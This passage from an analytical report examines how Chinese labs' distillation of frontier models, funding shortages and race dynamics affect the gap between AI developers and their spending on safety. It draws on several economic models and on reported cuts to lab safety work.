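If followers copy the leaders, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, because they need fewer experiments to learn what works. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, which doesn't fit, although there is a little evidence that Z.ai copied too. The testing company Andon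 Labs found that one of its models often identified itself as Claude, but the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

The share MiniMax spent on final runs depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's. That is a low estimate, since the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's figure is too high because it leaves out research run on hardware the company owns. Including that research would make Z.ai fit the prediction even less well.

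The share is also an imperfect sign of copying. A lab that copies heavily may spend little on final runs because it trains small models, or because it spends a lot on producing and filtering training data. The dollar amounts are more striking. OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax on research other than final runs, but a small company that copied nothing would also spend much less than OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, too little evidence to settle the question.

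### How far behind the followers are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on sale. Raschka (2026) measured this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and by this measure it grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model.

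Other measures show longer gaps. In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the nine benchmarks it used had non-public questions, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test.

| Who is behind | Measure | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
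| Best open-weight models | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Best Chinese models | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI's nine benchmarks | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The two averages come from Epoch AI, which also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The cyber estimate is from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Followers seem to lag more in some fields than in others. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. That same month, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that Kimi K3 had passed two of those models in a web design test.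 All these measures compare models that outsiders can use, so they understate the gap if the leaders keep better models private.

The followers have much less money. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The two companies together spent $357 million on research compute in the periods above, which would cover less than three days of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, both companies spent two to three times their revenue and expected no profit in the foreseeable future. Like OpenAI, they depend on investors, but on a far smaller scale. DeepSeek has also raised billions of dollars.

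Chips are a separate limit, because US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying many of the best ones. Chinese labs can rent capacity from cloud companies, use smuggled chips or buy Chinese chips, which are less advanced. MiniMax rents all of its research compute, and Z.ai seems to rent most of its own. In November 2026 the US government announced further restrictions. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

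### The dispute over distillation

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported in early 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling their models in violation of their terms of service. Anthropic gave the most detail, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

That September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper. They also called DeepSeek's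 figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after V3 and R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated its models, which may explain why GPT-5 is listed, but the dates still don't match. The mismatch doesn't undermine the agencies' general charge, which agrees with what the labs reported from their own records.

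Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied similar accusations. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, so the labs' complaint is mainly that the companies broke a contract.

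It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner had told the Senate in April that it was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. The number of exchanges indicates how widespread the practice is, but not how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. The limits of distillation support Toner's view, since the followers still had to pre-train large models and run reinforcement learning themselves.

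### If only the followers lose funding

The delay formula for labs with steady budgets gives a rough estimate of how much time copying saves. If training gets 10× cheaper each year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute is 12 months behind. If copying lets it match the leader's results with a third of the compute it would otherwise need, the effective gap in compute falls from 10× to 3.3×, and the delay falls to about six months. That is close to the average gap for Chinese models, although the match may be a coincidence. If training gets only 3× cheaper each year, the same lab is 13 months behind even with copying.

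Suppose the followers lose half their compute budgets and the leaders lose nothing. The effective gap doubles to 6.7×, and the delay grows from about six months to ten. After that one-time setback, the followers can advance as fast as before, because the leaders keep producing better models to learn from. Some followers would probably shut down. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, so plenty of competition would remain behind the frontier even if several failed.

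The leaders might even gain from the followers' trouble, because with fewer cheap rivals they could keep their prices higher and spend the extra revenue on research.

### If the leaders lose funding

If a loss of funding halved the leaders' pace while followers six months behind kept their old speed, the followers would catch up in a year. They would then have nothing left to copy and would have to find the next improvements themselves.

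Under the square-root rule, a follower with a tenth of a leader's original compute does research about 3.2 times more slowly than the leader originally did. A leader working at half its old pace is still faster than the followers, so they stay close behind it and the whole field moves at half speed. If the leaders stop research entirely, the followers catch up in six months and then advance the frontier at about a third of its old pace.

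| What happens | Frontier progress in two years, in months of progress at the old pace | Followers' gap at the end, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses funding | 24 | 6 |
| Followers lose half their compute | 24 | 10 |
| Leaders slow to half their old pace | 12 | Close to zero |
| Leaders stop research | About 6 | Followers are at the frontier |

In the third row, progress toward AGI would have halved, even though competition would look fiercer because more labs would be close to the front and prices would probably fall. Judging the race by the gap between the labs would therefore be misleading.

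The followers might do better than the last row suggests. Ten labs that each had a tenth of a leader's compute would together have as much as the leader, and they could in principle keep up its old pace if they shared every result and never repeated each other's experiments. Chinese developers already share a good deal by releasing papers and weights. But they also compete with each other, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed, so they would repeat a lot of work. If a leader failed, other companies would also hire its staff and rent its chips, but American rivals could use those chips more easily than Chinese companies could.

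Followers also invent things. DeepSeek developed its own methods for saving memory and for reinforcement learning, and labs short of compute have a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. But Epoch AI points out that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Those labs may not have needed so much compute to find them, but there is no recorded case of a group of poorer labs advancing the frontier for long without a richer one ahead of them.

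### What copying does to the leader's reward

Followers can also cause financial trouble for the leaders. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued decades ago that companies invest too little in knowledge that others can use without paying for it. Copying increases the risk that a cheaper equivalent will arrive before a lab recovers the cost of its model, though the lab may still keep some customers.

Suppose a lab spends $8 billion to develop a model that would earn $1 billion a month, after running costs, for a year. To break even, the share of its monthly profit that it has to keep after the copy appears is

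share = (development cost ÷ monthly profit − months of lead) ÷ (months of use − months of lead)

With a seven-month lead, the lab has to keep 20% of its profit for the remaining five months, but if the lead shrinks to three months, it has to keep 56% for nine months. A slightly shorter lead can therefore matter a lot to investors who expect the model to pay for itself.

Investors have worried about this. According to Gul, DeepSeek's success in early 2025 took $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) described fears in the summer of 2026 that models would become a commodity, with disastrous effects on the frontier labs' profit margins. They thought DeepSeek's R1 had done little economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. In *China’s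 Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warned that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative.

When Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale in October 2026, it cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, against 58 for Opus. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts had already slowed its revenue growth in the third quarter. Copying may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may ordinary competition from OpenAI and Google, and nobody has separated their effects.

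So far, copying has not cut off the leaders' funding. Their compute bills kept growing after the DeepSeek scare, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available when Anthropic held its record share offering. Investors may expect the leaders to keep most of their customers, or expect a prize so large that a few months of lost profit hardly matter. Lenders and landlords get no share of that prize, so they have more reason to worry.

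A leader can protect its reward by keeping its best models private or selling them only to selected customers, so that followers have no outputs to train on. This would matter most if AI took over much of AI research, because the leader could use its private model to improve the next one while its rivals learned from an older version. But a lab that keeps its best model off the market gives up revenue, which a lab short of money can least afford to do. Blocking suspected copiers is cheaper, although Toner warned that this would probably block some legitimate customers too.

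## What tighter budgets would do to safety

A shortage of money can slow labs down without making them more careful. Each lab still decides how to divide its budget between making its models more capable and making them safe. Economists have modeled this decision in several ways and disagree about whether poorer labs would be safer.

### When compute gets more expensive

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' performance. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, which destroys the prize and also costs every lab something. No lab can drop out. The two uses of compute work as follows:

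performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A and B are constants, while α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

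If a lab changes both kinds of compute by a factor of c, its safety changes by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

When the exponent is negative, a lab that cuts both uses equally becomes safer. Jensen and colleagues found that among identical labs, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, which means that performance grows faster than safety as labs scale up.

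Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that two labs each have a safety of 4, so the chance that neither causes a disaster is 64%. Compute then becomes so expensive that both labs use half as much.

| θ | Each lab's safety after the cut | Chance that neither lab causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 59% |
| 1 | 4 | 64% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 72% |

The example assumes that labs keep the same split of compute between performance and safety, but in the model they would adjust it. A lab that has become safer gains less from further safety work, so it moves some compute to performance and loses part of the safety improvement.

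Less capable systems may be easier to control. If capability makes safety much harder (a high θ), labs that can afford less capability will also be less dangerous. But in some markets only safe products sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where θ could be low or even negative. A poorer carmaker would then build a car that drives worse and is less safe.

The same result applies to a budget limit that affects similar labs equally. A lab that has reached its limit divides its money as if each dollar of compute cost one dollar plus the shadow price. If the shadow price is 1.5, the lab acts as if compute were 2.5 times as expensive.

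Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite one study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which suggests safety might keep up. But teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests may be much easier than controlling a system more capable than its developers. The model's results also come from solving it for many sets of numbers, so they are not general proofs.

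A shortage that leaves one lab much richer than the rest could have a different effect. In the model, giving a single lab cheap enough compute brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can't compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a modest advantage can make disaster more likely, because the rivals are still close enough to race. The result for a very large advantage assumes that labs want performance only to win. A lab that wanted AGI soon for its own sake might keep rushing even without rivals.

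### Fewer labs or poorer labs

Tighter funding can shrink every lab or force some out of the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) showed why the difference matters. Each firm in their model divides fixed resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

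Firms in this model may race even when winning has negative expected value. Suppose AGI is worth $400 billion to the winner if all goes well, but has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $800 billion. The winner can expect

0.6 × $400 billion − 0.4 × $800 billion = −$80 billion

A firm that loses the race has an expected loss of $320 billion, because it would suffer any disaster without a chance at the prize. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if someone will build it anyway, each firm is $240 billion better off winning than losing. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

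Making the disaster worse doesn't change this. If it cost each firm $8 trillion, winning would still be worth $240 billion more than losing. A catastrophe that hits everyone cancels out of each lab's decision, so its size does not deter anyone from racing. Tan found the same effect in a different model.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that reaching AGI has positive expected value for the firms only when there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI. It also makes AGI less likely to end in disaster if the number of firms is above the critical number, but more likely to if it is below.

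A likely reason for the change is that richer firms finish the race sooner. When the outcome is nearer, firms that expect it to be good have more to protect and less reason to rush, while firms that expect it to be bad whoever wins have more reason to try to win first.

| Effect of the funding squeeze | When AGI arrives | Risk of disaster once it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm shrinks, with few firms in the race | Later | Higher |
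| Every firm shrinks, with many firms in the race | Later | Lower |
| Some firms fail and the others take over their resources | Later | Lower |

In the last row, the industry has the same resources as before, but the remaining firms devote less of them to speed because they face fewer rivals. The 2024 takeovers of staff from Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were a small version of this. By the same logic, once tighter budgets have reduced the number of firms below the critical number, keeping the remaining firms poor makes them more dangerous. Dziuda suggested that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support them, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities.

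Nobody knows whether the five largest labs are above or below the critical number, so we can't tell from the model whether a squeeze on all of them would help. Even the claim that fewer firms are safer depends on the model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by one of the same economists, studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that kills everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. In that model, losing one of five labs could make the race more dangerous, and only a monopoly would remove the competitive pressure.

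### When labs can move compute between uses

Gan models the last stage of the race, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%, and the lab chooses how to split the rest. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win the prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain.

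| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the final stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but finishing early doesn't help them win | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the share that is best for the labs as a group | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of finishing earlier and takes some of its rivals' chances of winning. It bears only a third of the expected harm from the extra danger, because its two rivals also lose everything in a catastrophe. A rule that applies to all three labs takes all their losses into account and removes the advantage of getting ahead.

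These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from an example by the AI Futures Project. The racing labs' 50% research share is also an assumption, so the model is not evidence that labs would race this fast. The 69 months follow from those assumptions and require labs to stop nearly all capability research. If a common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best such rule would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

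The number of labs also matters. Two racing labs take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance. Going from five labs to four changes nothing, because either way the labs devote all the compute they can to capability research. Each lab in this comparison has its own compute, so removing one doesn't give the others more.

Gan doesn't examine a general shortage of compute, but the equations imply an answer. The pace of capability research depends on

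(research share × total compute)^0.5

A lab that loses half its compute can keep almost the same pace by nearly doubling the share it uses for capability research. Safety keeps its 5%, so the extra share has to come from compute that serves customers, and capability research can get at most 95%.

| Each lab's compute | Length of the final stage if labs keep their shares | Length if labs can change their shares |
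|---|---|---|
| All of it | 18 months | 18 months |
| Half | 22.1 months | 18.3 months |
| A quarter | 26.6 months | 22.4 months |

Halving labs' compute lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 66% if they keep dividing it in the same proportions, but only to about 74% if they can change the split. In this model, cutting labs' budgets is a poor substitute for a rule on how much capability research they may do.

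But the model leaves out revenue, so its labs lose nothing by abandoning customers. A real lab that did so would lose much of the money that pays for its chips. If investors withdrew but sales held up, a lab would probably protect its customers and might reduce the share of its compute that goes to research. If the shortage came from weak sales, it would have spare chips to give to researchers. The delay from halving compute could therefore be close to either figure in the table, or longer than 22.1 months.

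Gan's model also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount, which may make poor labs look safer than they are. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest grows with the square root of the safety share. If the same rule applied to the amount of safety compute, halving that amount would slow learning by about 15%. Labs that kept their research share would still learn about 5% more before the finish, because they would have four more months. Labs that moved compute from customers to research would learn about 13% less.

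### What labs have cut so far

The clearest case of a lab failing to provide promised safety resources happened at OpenAI, when investors were eager to fund the company. In July 2023 it pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to making superintelligence safe. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team responsible, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20%. Chips were scarce at the time, and other teams wanted them.

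Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, growth in its computing capacity would have made the pledged share small. If the pledge covered only the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2023, a fifth of that would have been about 2% of its capacity two years later. The pledge may also have covered compute that OpenAI had ordered but not received, in which case the share would have been larger.

Testing time has also shrunk without any shortage of money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to a growing number of reports that leading firms rush their tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced a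 $40 billion funding round.

OpenAI reorganized its safety staff in 2026, and money may have played some part. In July it merged safety with research as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times reported that at the end of that month OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company described this as streamlining before a share listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the people responsible for each kind of risk all report to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

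Preparing to sell shares is a financial motive, but OpenAI made these changes before it had trouble raising money in September. It dismissed several safety researchers around the beginning of October, when investors were becoming more reluctant. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI's stated reason was a breach of trust, which is unrelated to cost. Its real reason may have been different, but these cases are weak evidence that a shortage of money leads to cuts in safety.

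Large cash reserves have not led labs to slow down on their own either. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as showing that even Anthropic, with its large reserves, would not pace its development alone, though he also thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A spokesperson told City AM, in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. In the same article, Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks, speaking personally, named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep developing AI despite believing that it could cause human extinction.

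These cases suggest that competition limits safety work at rich labs too. They can't show how much worse a real shortage would be, because no frontier lab has yet had to make deep cuts. Also, no lab is known to have slowed down for lack of money and used the extra time for safety.

### More time or less safety work

A shortage of money might help safety by giving researchers more time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would shorten the time left for alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, and divert resources from safety research. A shortage could restore the lost time but leave safety research with even fewer resources.

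If safety research has square-root returns, the amount done before AGI arrives is proportional to

months remaining × √(monthly safety budget)

If a shortage extended the time remaining before AGI from 18 months to 22, labs could cut their monthly safety budget by about 18% and still get as much safety work done. A deeper cut would leave them less prepared when AGI arrived, despite the delay. This calculation treats every month as equally useful, although some safety research may need more capable models to study, and a shortage would delay those models too.

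Labs gain little by cutting safety compute first. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. If it moved all of that to capability research, the equation Tadepalli uses implies that software progress would speed up by less than 3%. A lab that badly needed money would find much larger savings elsewhere.

Tighter budgets would make it more tempting to skip tests. If a new model would earn $1 billion a month, releasing it a month earlier could bring in about that much and might also put the lab ahead of a rival. Long leases make computing costs hard to cut, so cuts would fall on staff and outside contractors, and safety researchers and independent testers could lose their jobs. Capability researchers would face the same risk unless managers thought they were more likely to bring in new money.

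Firms would probably keep doing some safety work under tighter budgets. *Regulation by Insurance* points out that fierce competition should lead firms to prevent many kinds of accidents, because safety is often part of a product's quality. For example, a chatbot that leaks private data or gives dangerous advice can lose customers. Research on catastrophes that may be years away brings in no sales soon, and the paper argues that firms already neglect it. Tighter budgets would therefore probably hurt this research more than ordinary product safety, even though it would benefit most from extra time.

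A lab that wanted to protect its safety research would still have to find the compute somewhere. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), taking compute from customers leaves the pace of capability research unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows the lab down. The better source depends on how much the lab's services would improve once it finished that research. But one frontier lab's accounts showed at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than paying customers. Gan calculated that, with this split, taking more from capability research would hurt customers less. It would also protect revenue for a lab short of money.

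Few labs would choose to do this alone, since it would slow them down while their rivals kept racing. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a lab commits to a certain level of safety in return for cheaper compute. A lab short of money would have more reason than a rich one to accept such a contract.
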